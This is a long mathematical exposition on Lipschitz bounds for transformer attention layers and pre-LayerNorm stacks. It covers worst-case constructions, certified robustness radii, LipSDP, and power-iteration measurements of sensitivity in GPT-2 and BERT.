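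The quantity ‖A‖R² is also the largest possible attention score between two tokens. For ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and 1,024 tokens, the bound is about 11,000. A value of 100 isn't extreme, since R² = 768 at width 768 with γ = 1, so ‖A‖ need only be about 0.13. In trained GPT-2 and BERT models run on text, Castin and colleagues found values between about 100 and 1,000 for a related quantity that never exceeds ‖A‖R².

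The 4 in the formula is unnecessary. Castin and colleagues' proof ends with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which lowers the bound to about 5,550. The 4 would come from the fact that a token can be as far as 2R from the average, but the proof uses a tighter bound of R² on the weighted mean of the squared distances.

The √3 can go as well. By the triangle inequality, the combined length of the three parts is at most the sum of their lengths, which gives

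‖V‖ (‖A‖R²(√n + 1) + √n).

This is never larger than the version with √3, and for the same values it is about 3,330.

For masked attention, Castin and colleagues state the bound with n + 1:

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)^½.

The proof for masked attention is the same as for unmasked attention, except that token i's sums stop at j = i. The published masked bound looks twice as good only because the unmasked formula contains an unnecessary 4. Masking doesn't remove the √n factor in the worst case, because every later token can attend to the first one.

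Some models add bias vectors to the queries and keys. A key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query. A query bias raises the limit on query length from ‖Q‖R to ‖Q‖R plus the length of the bias, and the key part of the bound grows accordingly.

Earlier bounds were much worse for long texts. Luo and colleagues quote one by Hu and colleagues with a factor of n(n + 1). For 1,024 tokens, that factor is more than a million, while √n is 32.

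Castin and colleagues also give a variant for a known set of tokens. It replaces ‖A‖R² with ρr, where r is the largest distance between any two tokens and ρ is the largest length of any Axᵢ. This can be much smaller if the tokens lie close together. The variant is incorrect as stated, but it is correct if ρ also limits the length of every Aᵀxᵢ. To see the problem, suppose the tokens lie along one axis, and A sends a second axis to the first and everything else to zero. Then every Axᵢ is zero, so ρ = 0, but moving a token along the second axis still changes its scores for the others.

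### How far the bound is from the true constant

A lower bound needs only one steep input. For the case where V is the identity matrix, Castin and colleagues build one from an eigenvector of A, a unit vector u that A merely rescales. Suppose the eigenvalue is −λ, with λ positive. Put one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. Each token in the crowd gives the lone token a score of λR² and every other member of the crowd a score of −λR². Unless the crowd is enormous, nearly all of its attention goes to the lone token. When that token moves, n − 1 outputs move with it, so the Lipschitz constant is at least

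√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2λR²)).

This is at least √(n − 1)/2 for texts of up to 1 + e^(2λR²) tokens. For 1,024 tokens, this lower bound is about 16, and it holds if λR² is at least 3.5. In the trained models that Castin and colleagues examined, λR² was in the hundreds, where the formula gives almost √(n − 1), or about 32 for 1,024 tokens. If A has only positive eigenvalues, a similar arrangement works with λ equal to one eighth of the largest eigenvalue.

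Castin and colleagues call their upper bound tight, referring to its growth rate in n. The upper and lower bounds both grow like √n, so no proof could replace the √n in the upper bound with, say, log n over the practical range of lengths. For the values above, however, the upper bound is about 11,000 and the lower bound is about 16, a ratio of roughly 700. The lower bound has no factor of ‖A‖R² because it uses only the copying part.

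Another of their examples shows that the constant can also grow with R². It extends the three-token proof to more tokens, with one token at zero, half of the others at Ru and half at −Ru. When A is a multiple of the identity, the query part alone gives a slope close to ‖A‖R², which is 100 here.

An arrangement that uses the key part gets much closer to the upper bound. Let V be the identity, and let A send the third coordinate axis to the first, stretched by ‖A‖, and all other axes to zero. Set ‖A‖R² = 100 and place 1,024 tokens, all of length R, as follows:

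- token 1 at R(0.28, 0.96, 0)
- token 2 at R(0.28, −0.96, 0)
- tokens 3 to 1,024 at R(0, 0, 1)

For each of the last 1,022 tokens, tokens 1 and 2 have an attention score of 28 and the others have a score of 0, so the attention weight is split equally between the first two. Moving token 1 a small distance t along the first axis raises its score by 100t/R. This shifts weight to it from token 2 and changes the second coordinate of all 1,022 averages by about 48t. The combined change is about 48t × √1,022, or 1,530t. If token 2 also moves the same distance in the opposite direction, the slope rises to about 2,170.

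The constant for this A is therefore between 2,170 and 3,330. Most of the factor of 700 came from a weak lower bound, and the published upper bound is only about five times too large here. The arrangement also works with a causal mask because the two influential tokens come first. No formula that uses only ‖V‖, ‖A‖R² and n can give a valid bound below 2,170 for these values, so substantially better bounds require more information. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), for example, uses the attention pattern on the actual text. The layer is also much less steep on ordinary text than in the worst case, and Castin and colleagues measured growth closer to n^(1/4) in several models.

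The √n comes from the token-sum norm. No single output in the example moves by more than about 100 times the change in a token. In the worst-token norm, Emadi's bound does not depend explicitly on sequence length.

### A bound that does not depend on length

The √n growth cannot continue indefinitely. Scores lie between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so a token's attention weight is at most e^(2‖A‖R²) times an equal share of 1/n. When n is much larger than e^(2‖A‖R²), no single token can receive most of the attention weight from the others.

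Castin and colleagues, using calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, give a bound that holds for every length:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

The proof uses a mean-field description, which treats a text as a distribution of tokens in space. It measures how far apart two texts are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square movement that turns one distribution into the other. The same formula holds for masked attention if the distance compares only tokens at the same position.

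The exponential makes this bound useless at realistic values. For ‖V‖ = 1 and 1,024 tokens, the bounds compare as follows.

| ‖A‖R² | Published √n bound | With n + 1 | Without √3 | Length-independent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 78 | 65 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 557 | 362 | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 11,100 | 5,550 | 3,330 | 2 × 10^89 |

The length-independent bound is tighter than the published √n bound for texts of at least 59 tokens when ‖A‖R² is 1, but only for texts of at least about 4 × 10^173 tokens when ‖A‖R² is 100.

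Even so, the Lipschitz constant really can grow exponentially with R². Castin and colleagues show this with the same lone token and crowd, again with V equal to the identity, but let the crowd grow to about e^(2λR²) tokens. Each token in the crowd then places half its attention weight on the lone token and half on the crowd. A small movement of the lone token now shifts weight across a distance of 2R in every output, and for large R the constant is at least about (λR²/2)e^(λR²). If A is symmetric, the exponent λR² is between 2 and 16 times smaller than the one in the upper bound. With λR² = 100, this example would need a text of about 7 × 10^86 tokens.

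Sinkhorn attention also removes the √n, by normalising the weights differently. It rescales the table of weights until its columns, as well as its rows, have equal sums, so no token can receive all the attention in the text. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a length-independent bound for it, but this bound also contains an exponential. Its main factor is 1 + 2Be^(4B), where B is a parameter of the theorem, and is already 110 for B = 1.

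### Very large tokens

For most arrangements of tokens, the local Lipschitz constant of attention stays bounded as the tokens grow, despite the factor R². Castin and colleagues considered an arrangement X of n tokens with length at most 1 and multiplied every token by R, keeping n fixed. They proved that if each token has a single highest-scoring token, then the local Lipschitz constant at RX is at most about ‖V‖√n for large enough R. For 1,024 tokens and ‖V‖ = 1, this limit is 32.

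As the tokens grow, the gaps between their scores grow in proportion to R². Softmax then puts almost all the weight on the highest score, and the remaining weight shrinks exponentially. The query and key parts contain R² multiplied by this remaining weight, so they tend to zero. Only the copying part remains, so each output changes only with the token that has the highest score.

In the three-token example, the slope changes abruptly. With the tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 1 reduces the slope to 0.009, because the token at 10 then has more than 99.98 per cent of the attention weight.

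The theorem excludes arrangements in which two tokens tie for the highest score. These have measure zero, so tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never form one. Castin and colleagues list only the cases where Axᵢ is zero or two tokens are identical, but two different tokens can also tie when the line between them is perpendicular to Axᵢ. Those cases also have measure zero, so the theorem still holds. Ties between identical tokens are harmless because shifting weight from one copy to the other doesn't change the average.

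Ties between different tokens can make the slope large. Both the zero token in Kim and colleagues' proof and the arrangement with slope 2,170 depend on such ties. A Lipschitz constant has to cover these cases however rare they are. The steep region around a tie narrows as R grows, but the slope inside it rises like R². The large-radius result therefore can't replace the √n bound in a certificate unless a separate argument shows that no allowed change to the input makes two scores equal.

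Castin and colleagues consider the limit too simple a model of real attention. In trained models, each token usually spreads its weight over several others.

### Several heads

Multiplying the concatenated heads by the output matrix amounts to adding one contribution per head. If head h has the Lipschitz constant L_h and W_h is the block of the output matrix that acts on it, then the whole layer has a constant of at most

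Σ_h ‖W_h‖ L_h.

Castin and colleagues take this sum from Kim and colleagues. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each attention layer. If each head has ‖W_h‖ = 1 and a bound of 11,000, the layer's bound is about 133,000.

The sum of the heads' bounds is usually too large because it assumes that every head reaches its worst case on the same input and for the same change. The heads have different matrices, so an input and change that strongly affect one head's output may barely affect the others. The sum also adds the lengths of the heads' outputs as though they all pointed in the same direction. In the extreme case, two heads have identical queries, keys and values but opposite output matrices, so their outputs cancel. Their combined Lipschitz constant is 0, but the sum is twice the bound for one head. This case is also an exception to Kim and colleagues' claim that their proof extends to any number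 of heads, though trained heads are unlikely to cancel exactly.

For L2 attention, Kim and colleagues combine the heads differently, and the step works for any kind of attention. They place the outputs of all heads side by side in one long vector, whose change has a length of at most the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Multiplying by the full output matrix W_O then gives a bound of

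‖W_O‖ √(Σ_h L_h²).

With ‖W_O‖ = 1, the bound for the 12 heads falls to about 38,400. This improvement can disappear if all the heads write in the same directions, because ‖W_O‖ can then be as large as √12 even though every ‖W_h‖ is 1, which brings the bound back to 133,000. Both formulas are valid, so one can use whichever gives the smaller bound.

Some models also multiply each head's output by a learned gate, a number between 0 and c that depends on the token. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* bounds the gated layer by c‖W_O‖(L + Mg/4), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the concatenated heads, M is the largest norm of their concatenated output for one token, and g is the largest row norm of the gate's weight matrix. The 1/4 is the maximum slope of the sigmoid that computes the gate. The bound holds only if the gate's input changes no more than the layer's input does.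 For 12 heads with ‖V‖ = 1 and token vectors of norm 27.7, M is at most 96, so with g = 1 the gate adds only 24 to an L of 38,400.

Neither way of combining heads accounts for how their matrices fit together. Castin and colleagues leave a finer estimate to future work.

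## Bounds for a whole pre-LayerNorm stack

A transformer applies its layers one after another, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole model. The choice of norm matters more here than for one attention head, because a head's bound in the token-sum norm grows like √n for a text of n tokens, and a product over twelve layers includes that factor twelve times. The worst-token norm, which Emadi uses, avoids this repeated growth, and converting the final bound to the token-sum norm adds only one factor of √n.

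### Attention in the worst-token norm

Suppose every normalised token entering attention has length at most R, and the tokens then change by small vectors, the longest of which has length h. Measuring root-mean-square size instead of length divides R and h by √d, but the ratio of output change to input change stays the same.

A head's output for token i is Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ, the average of the value vectors vⱼ weighted by the attention weights pᵢⱼ. A change in either the value vectors or the attention weights can change the output, and Emadi bounds the two effects separately.

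In the path through the values, the attention weights stay fixed. Each value moves by at most ‖W_V‖h, where W_V is the head's value matrix. The attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the weighted average of the values also moves by at most ‖W_V‖h, however many tokens there are.

The path through the attention weights takes three steps:

- In each score, the query moves by at most ‖W_Q‖h and multiplies a key of length at most ‖W_K‖R, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Each score therefore changes by at most 2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖Rh/√d_h.
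- By an identity for softmax that Emadi proves, the absolute changes in one token's weights add up to at most the largest change in any of its scores.
- Each value has length at most ‖W_V‖R, so the output moves by at most this length times the total change in the weights.

Adding the two paths, summing over the heads and multiplying by the norm of the output matrix W_O gives

L_MHA = ‖W_O‖ Σ_h (‖W_V‖ + (2R²/√d_h) ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖‖W_V‖),

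where each head has its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. The argument bounds the Jacobian at one input. It extends to changes of any size because the inputs whose tokens have length at most R form a convex set. It also covers causal masks, since a masked row of weights still sums to 1. Emadi assumes that the projections have no biases and that dropout is off, because dropout would stop the weights from summing to 1.

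The values path is the copying part of the change in the token-sum proof, and the weights path combines the key and query parts. With A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_h, one head's bound is ‖W_V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²), which is the earlier ‖V‖(‖A‖R²(√n + 1) + √n) with √n replaced by 1. At width 768, with heads of width 64 and all spectral norms equal to 1, R² is 768 and ‖A‖R² is at most 96. The worst-token bound for one head is then 193, while the token-sum bound for 1,024 tokens is 3,200.

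The bound of 193 is almost the best possible. Let u and a be perpendicular unit vectors, and let A multiply u by 1/8 and a by −1/8. Place three tokens at Ru, −Ru and Ra. The third token's attention scores are 0 for each of the first two tokens and −96 for itself, so it splits its attention evenly between the first two. Now move the third token by t along u, the first by −t along a and the second by t along a. The first token's score rises by Rt/4 and the second's falls by the same amount. If the value matrix preserves u, the third token's output moves by 192t. A valid bound that uses only these norms therefore cannot be below 192.

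Emadi's formula sums the bounds for each head, which gives L_MHA = 12 × 193 = 2,316 for 12 heads with unit norms. The square root of the sum of their squares is also a valid bound in this norm, and it is tighter, at √12 × 193 = 669.

Doubling every spectral norm multiplies the term for the weights path by 16, because it contains four matrices, and the term for the values path by four, because it contains two. Earlier versions of Emadi's paper also derived a rule for how weights should scale with depth, but Emadi withdrew the rule after a reader found a counterexample and reviewers found an error in the derivation. In the current version, Emadi warns that the four-matrix term alone does not imply any such general rule.

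### From attention to a full layer

The feed-forward part's bound, L_FFN, is ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ times the steepest slope of its activation function. That slope is 1 for ReLU and about 1.129 for GELU, a smooth alternative that GPT-2 uses.

Layer normalisation caps the tokens' length at R = √d(max|γ| + max|β|), and its slope is at most L_LN = max|γ|/√ε. With the 1 that each residual connection adds, the two halves of a pre-LN layer have the bounds 1 + L_LN L_MHA and 1 + L_LN L_FFN, and the layer has the bound

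(1 + L_LN L_MHA)(1 + L_LN L_FFN).

The bound holds for a residual stream of any size. The formula also applies to RMSNorm, which Emadi lists as an open extension, because RMSNorm has the same limits on slope and size as LayerNorm.

For a post-LN layer, Emadi proves the bound L_LN²(1 + L_MHA)(1 + L_FFN). Multiplying one L_LN into each bracket makes the comparison easier:

(L_LN + L_LN L_MHA)(L_LN + L_LN L_FFN).

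The post-LN formula differs from the pre-LN formula only in having L_LN in place of 1, so its bound is larger when L_LN exceeds 1 and smaller when L_LN is below 1. The post-LN bound applies from the second layer on, where the previous layer has already normalised the input. The first layer needs a separate limit on the size of its tokens. Emadi stresses that these bounds do not explain why pre-LN models are easier to train.

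A model without normalisation avoids the factor L_LN but loses the cap on token length. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalisation from their transformers, so they have to bound the size of the tokens at each layer before they can bound the slope of attention on tokens of that size.

### What the residual connection does

Let J_k be the Jacobian of the k-th sublayer together with its normalisation. The Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of the matrices I + J_k, and multiplying it out gives

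I + Σ_k J_k + (all products of two or more J_k).

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of this matrix. The identity term passes the gradient from the last layer to the first unchanged. A post-LN stack has no such term, because every term in its expansion contains one normalisation Jacobian per sublayer.

The direct path does not guarantee a large gradient, since the other terms can cancel it. In Emadi's example, the steps act on a single number, alternately adding and subtracting a fraction a of its current value, which multiplies it by 1 + a and then by 1 − a. For a = 0.5 and 24 steps, the true slope is 0.75^12, or about 0.03. The composition rule gives a bound of 1.5^24, or about 16,800, because it uses the size of each change but not its sign.

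Such cancellation can make a stack's true constant smaller than 1, but the product of the bounds is always at least 1. The product also grows quickly even if the sublayers do not magnify anything. In the simplest case, given by Newhouse and colleagues, a block computes the identity, so adding its output to its input doubles the input. The constant 2 is exact here, and 24 such steps multiply the input by 2^24, about 17 million. If each block computed minus the identity instead, a single step would send every input to zero, but the composition rule would still give a bound of 2 per step.

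Luo and colleagues prove a general version of the rule for networks with skip connections. They multiply the constants along each route from input to output and add the results. A stack with 24 residual steps has 2^24 routes, since a route can go through either the sublayer or the identity at each step. They describe a second formula, which multiplies the bounds of successive segments, as much tighter, but the two are equal for a chain of residual steps because expanding the product gives the sum over routes.

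### A 12-layer example

Consider a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small: 12 layers, width 768, and 12 heads of width 64. Let every weight matrix have spectral norm 1, with γ = 1, β = 0, ε = 10^−5 and GELU activations. Trained matrices usually have larger norms, so the example is a generous one. The steps for one layer are:

- normalisation slope: 1/√ε = 316.2
- attention: 12 × (1 + 2 × 768/8) = 12 × 193 = 2,316
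- attention half of the layer: 1 + 316.2 × 2,316 ≈ 732,000
- feed-forward half: 1 + 316.2 × 1.129 ≈ 358
- whole layer: 732,000 × 358 ≈ 2.6 × 10^8

Twelve layers give (2.6 × 10^8)^12, or about 10^101. The sources of these 101 orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Part | Factor per layer | Orders of magnitude over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two normalisations | 100,000 | 60.0 |
| Path through the attention weights | 193 | 27.4 |
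| Sum over 12 heads | 12 | 13.0 |
| GELU slope | 1.129 | 0.6 |
| Identity terms | 1.003 | 0.01 |

The identity terms contribute almost nothing because the sublayer bounds are so large. The route that passes through all 24 sublayers accounts for 97 per cent of the sum over routes. Identity terms matter more when the sublayer bounds are smaller, as the next table shows. Each row after the first uses a more favourable assumption.

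| Assumption | Factor per layer | Bound for 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation slope 316 | 2.6 × 10^8 | 10^101 |
| Normalisation slope 1 | 4,930 | 2 × 10^44 |
| As above, with heads combined by the root of the sum of squares | 1,430 | 7 × 10^37 |
| As above, with attention weights fixed | 9.5 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Every sublayer has constant 1 | 4 | 1.7 × 10^7 |

Reducing the normalisation slope to 1 lowers the bound by 57 orders of magnitude rather than 60, because the identity path then raises the feed-forward half's factor from 1.129 to 2.129.

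Other settings change the total bound by many orders of magnitude. With ε = 10^−6, the bound is about 10^113. If every spectral norm is 2 instead of 1, it is about 10^123. The post-LN formula gives 4.9 × 10^8 per layer and about 10^104 for twelve layers, ignoring the separate condition on the first layer. The 774-million-parameter models in Emadi's experiments have 36 layers, width 1,280 and 20 heads. With unit norms and the same ε, the bound for a stack of that shape is about 10^319, which is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number.

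A certificate needs a bound all the way to the scores, which includes the final normalisation and the output matrix. If that matrix also has norm 1, the complete bound is 316 × 10^101, or more precisely 3.3 × 10^103. The model reads its next-token prediction from the last token alone. The change in that token's scores is at most the complete bound times the length of the largest change in any input token, so this use of the bound needs no factor of √n. For a margin of 5,

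radius = 5 / (√2 × 3.3 × 10^103) ≈ 10^−103.

The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 10^−45. The certificate therefore covers no 32-bit input except the original one.

With a normalisation slope of 1 throughout, the radius is about 10^−44. An actual certificate would have nearly this radius if every token of the text has a standard deviation of at least 1 at every normalisation. A change that small provably moves the tokens very little until the last layer, so the slopes stay close to 1 and the radius needs only a small correction. Input embeddings usually have a standard deviation below 1. A normalisation before attention with slope 50, typical of freshly initialised embeddings, shrinks the radius by another factor of about 50.

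Certifying a radius of 0.01 at the same margin would require a complete bound of at most 354. If the final normalisation has slope 1, the 12 layers can contribute an average factor of at most 1.63 each. Each sublayer together with its normalisation would need a constant of at most about 0.28, but attention alone has a bound of 2,316 in this example.

### Worst cases that need not coincide

As in a plain feed-forward network, the product of the layer bounds is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In a transformer, a single input text must also put every layer at its steepest point. There is no reason to expect a trained model to meet either condition.

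Even within a layer, the components are steepest at different inputs. GELU is steepest at an input of about 1.41, and its slope at zero is only 0.5. Without biases, a token at which layer normalisation is steepest enters GELU as zero, where GELU's slope is less than half of what the bound assumes. The attention bound likewise assumes full-size tokens, for which normalisation is far from its steepest.

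The product of spectral norms also does not account for how the main directions of neighbouring weight matrices align. Scaman and Virmaux considered ReLU networks in which these directions are independent random vectors. Luo and colleagues explain that in wide networks of this kind, the product is too large by a factor of roughly π for each pair of neighbouring layers. Trained layers are not independent, and the estimate does not cover attention. If it did apply to the 23 junctions between 24 sublayers, it would remove about 11 of the 101 orders of magnitude.

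However, the worst cases can very nearly coincide if someone chooses the weights to make them do so. Take the 12-layer model again and let u be a unit vector whose coordinates sum to zero. Give the last token equal coordinates, and place half of the other tokens far out along u and half equally far along −u. In every head, let the queries, keys and values depend only on a token's component along u, and let the output matrix write the result back along u. Let the feed-forward part return half of the component along u. (Two hidden units with opposite weights do this, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z.)

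Normalisation maps the last token to zero, so it attends equally to all the others, and their values cancel. Attention adds nothing to the last token, and neither does the feed-forward part. The token therefore reaches every normalisation with equal coordinates, where the slope is 316. If it moves slightly along u, its attention shifts towards one of the two groups, and the output pushes it further along u. In a long text, each attention half multiplies the movement by about 105,000 and each feed-forward half by about 159. Twelve layers multiply it by about 5 × 10^86. (The cancellation is exact without a causal mask. With one it is slightly off, but by too little to matter if the other tokens are large enough.)

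The true Lipschitz constant of this stack is therefore between 5 × 10^86 and 10^101, although every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. The remaining gap comes from adding the heads' bounds, the unused key part and the slope of GELU. No formula that uses only the dimensions, the spectral norms, γ and ε can give a valid upper bound below 5 × 10^86 here. Proving that a trained model is much less sensitive than this requires more detailed information about its weights or the particular text.

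### Methods for feed-forward networks

For plain feed-forward networks, analysing neighbouring layers together gives better bounds. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Luo and colleagues review, does this with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix.

The method assumes that each activation function acts on one coordinate at a time and has a slope between two known numbers α and β. If a neuron's input changes by z, its output changes by some y with

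(y − αz)(y − βz) ≤ 0.

Now let a network with one hidden layer have the weight matrices W₀ and W₁. An input change v changes the neurons' inputs by z = W₀v and the network's output by W₁y, where z and y are now vectors with one entry per neuron. LipSDP looks for the smallest t and for non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

‖W₁y‖² − t‖v‖² − 2 Σᵢ λᵢ(yᵢ − αzᵢ)(yᵢ − βzᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors v and y. For changes that can really occur, the products in the sum are zero or negative, so the last term only adds to the left side. It follows that ‖W₁y‖² ≤ t‖v‖², and √t is a Lipschitz bound.

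A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs shows the gain. Suppose the first weight matrix multiplies the two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and 1. Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product of norms is 1. But each coordinate is multiplied by 1 in one layer and by 0.1 in the other, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1. LipSDP gives exactly this value, with multipliers of 0.01 and 1.

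Other methods, including Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, rely on the on–off behaviour of ReLU. Fast-Lip, for example, finds the neurons that stay on or stay off throughout a small region around the input and uses them to bound each coordinate of the gradient.

Neither kind of method transfers directly to a pre-LN transformer. Each softmax output depends on all the scores in its row, and each normalisation output depends on all the coordinates of its token, so neither function acts on one coordinate at a time. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, so no fixed pair of slopes α and β holds for inputs of every size. The Jacobians of softmax and normalisation vary continuously, so a finite list of on–off patterns cannot describe them.

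GELU causes a smaller difficulty. Its slope ranges from about −0.129 to 1.129, which LipSDP's general inequality allows. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that earlier methods for training under LipSDP constraints set α, the lower bound on the slope, to zero. This excludes GELU, which decreases for sufficiently negative inputs, and any other activation that decreases anywhere.

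LipSDP can still bound each feed-forward part separately, but the bound for the 12-layer example would remain too large to be useful. Even if every feed-forward part had a constant of zero, the attention halves alone would give 732,000^12, or about 10^70. A substantial improvement has to include attention and normalisation in the joint analysis. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is one study of optimisation methods for attention itself. Conic programs are a broader class that includes semidefinite programs.

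### A limit on the scores at any depth

The final normalisation limits how far the scores can move, whatever happens in the layers before it. The vector that enters the output matrix W_U is a normalised token, so the score vector is no longer than

‖W_U‖ √d (max|γ| + max|β|),

plus the length of the output bias if there is one. In the example this limit is 27.7, for 12 layers or for 1,000. The scores for any two texts can differ by at most twice as much, 55.4.

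In *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, Ganapavarapu (2025) derives a different limit by adding up the blocks' contributions. Each sublayer reads a normalised input, so its output has a maximum length. The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and these outputs, and the output matrix maps the set of all such sums to a region that contains every possible score vector. This limit grows with depth because it leaves out the final normalisation. In the example, each attention sublayer adds a vector of length at most 96, and each feed-forward sublayer adds a vector of length at most 27.7. After 12 layers, the limit on the score vector's length is 1,485 plus the length of the embedding. Including the final normalisation reduces this limit to 27.7, but Ganapavarapu's sum is still useful for bounding how much any one layer can contribute to the residual stream.

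A slope bound and a range bound hold together, so the change in the scores is at most the smaller of the two. In the example,

change in scores ≤ min(3.3 × 10^103 ‖δ‖, 55.4),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the largest change in any input token. The slope bound is the smaller one only when ‖δ‖ is below about 1.7 × 10^−102. For every larger perturbation, it adds nothing to what the range bound already gives.

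Inside the stack, the slope bound also exceeds any possible change after very few layers. If an input token changes by 10^−8, the slope bound limits the change to 2.6 after one layer and 7 × 10^8 after two. But the outputs of the four sublayers in those two layers have limited lengths, so no token can change by more than about 495.

A range bound cannot replace the slope bound in a certificate. Because it is the same for every input, it could prove a prediction stable only if the model made that prediction for every text.

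## Sensitivity measured in trained transformers

The bound of 10^101 for a 12-layer stack covers every possible input, including arrangements of token vectors that no text produces. Measuring the local Lipschitz constant shows how sensitive a trained model is at an input it actually receives. The local constant is easiest to measure for a single attention layer or for the softmax inside it.

### Power iteration

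The Jacobian of an attention layer is impractical to store in full. With 100 tokens of width 768, the input and the output each have 76,800 coordinates, so the matrix has 5.9 billion entries and takes up about 24 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. With 1,024 tokens, it takes up about 2.5 terabytes.

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of the Jacobian J without storing J. It needs only two operations, both of which automatic differentiation provides:

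- the Jacobian-vector product Ju, which is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction u
- the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀw, which is what backpropagation computes

Each costs about as much as a few runs of the layer. Castin and colleagues start from a random direction u₀ of length 1 and repeat

v_k = Jᵀ(Ju_k), u_{k+1} = v_k / ‖v_k‖.

Each step multiplies the part of u along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the steepest direction gradually takes over. The estimate of the norm is ‖Ju_k‖, which equals the square root of u_k · v_k. (Their appendix gives u_k · v_k itself as the estimate, but that number converges to ‖J‖². Their plots probably show the norm, because the growth on their constructed inputs matches the theory for the norm and not for its square.)

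For example, suppose J has singular values 3 and 1, and u₀ lies halfway between the two singular directions. The successive estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Apart from rounding, they can only approach 3 from below, because J stretches no unit vector by more than ‖J‖ = 3.

The result is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which is itself a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any region around the input. The measurement therefore certifies nothing about nearby inputs. In the three-token attention example, moving the first token from 1 to 0 raised the slope from 0.009 to 67.

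A measured local constant limits how large a certified radius can be. Every valid Lipschitz bound L is at least as large as the local constant at the input, so the radius margin/(√2 L) can be no larger than its value when L equals the local constant. If the margin is 5 and the local constant from embeddings to scores is 1,000, no proof can get a radius above about 0.0035 from this formula.

Power iteration in this form uses the token-sum norm. Converting to the worst-token norm can change the value by a factor of up to √n in either direction, where n is the number of tokens, so a measured value of 20 on a 100-token text corresponds to a worst-token value between 2 and 200.

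### Attention layers in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the sensitivity of attention layers in GPT-2, a pre-LN language model, and BERT, a post-LN text encoder. Both models have 12 layers, 12 heads and width 768. They ran BERT with and without a causal mask, and GPT-2 with trained and random weights.

The researchers took texts from *Alice in Wonderland* and from AG News, a collection of news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran the model on ten non-overlapping passages and recorded the vectors that entered a chosen attention layer. They then measured the local Lipschitz constant of that layer alone. The figures therefore exclude the slope of the preceding normalisation, which in a pre-LN model can enlarge or shrink the effect of a change in the residual stream.

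In BERT and in the untrained GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), with or without a mask and at different depths. Growth at that rate multiplies the constant by 2.7 between 2 and 100 tokens, while √n growth would multiply it by 7.1. A fit over such short texts is weak evidence about texts of thousands of tokens.

The slower growth is plausible because √n growth requires many tokens to attend to the same one. At the opposite extreme, when a text repeats one token n times, every token attends equally to all the others, and the local constant of a head is ‖V‖ for any n. Ordinary text lies between these extremes.

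Castin and colleagues first used gradient ascent to look for inputs with larger local Lipschitz constants, but it worked poorly because there are many local optima. They then used the arrangement from their lower bound, with one token far out along an eigenvector of one head's A and all the others either half as far out on the same side or equally far out on the opposite side. On these inputs the constant grew like √n.

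For BERT, this took distances of 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average length of its token vectors on real text. The untrained GPT-2 needed a distance of 100, although its token vectors have a length of about 27.7 on real text, and shorter distances gave slower growth.

These vectors need not correspond to any text. In the halfway arrangement, one token is twice as long as the rest. With γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalisation gives almost every token the same length, so it could produce this arrangement only from tokens with very little variance. The constructed inputs also test only the growth with n and don't show whether a trained layer can reach the factor ‖A‖R² in the proven √n bound.

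In the trained GPT-2, however, the local constant could grow faster than √n. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed limit R on token length. In the trained GPT-2, the average length of a normalised token changes with the length of the passage. Castin and colleagues attribute this to the model's learned positional encoding, a vector added to each token according to its position. Because the bound contains R², tokens that are 20 per cent longer allow a constant about 44 per cent larger. The measured growth therefore combines the effects of more tokens and longer ones.

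The n^(1/4) rate therefore comes from a trained post-LN model and an untrained pre-LN model. The only trained pre-LN model in the experiment did not follow it.

### How sensitive softmax can be

Let p be the attention weights of one token. The Jacobian of softmax depends only on these weights:

M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* proves its bound from the column sums of the softmax Jacobian. In column i, the diagonal entry is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same amount, so the total is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The largest of these column sums is the operator norm for the 1-norm. The matrix is symmetric, so its rows have the same sums, and the largest row sum is the operator norm for the ∞-norm. An interpolation inequality then gives the bound of 1/2 for every p-norm in between, including the Euclidean norm.

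In the Euclidean norm, the ratio of softmax's output change to its input change approaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share almost all the attention weight equally. The experiment ran GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 questions from PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, and added small random changes to the attention scores. The largest ratio over all heads, layers and tokens was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so a single sensitive row of attention weights was enough to produce each figure.

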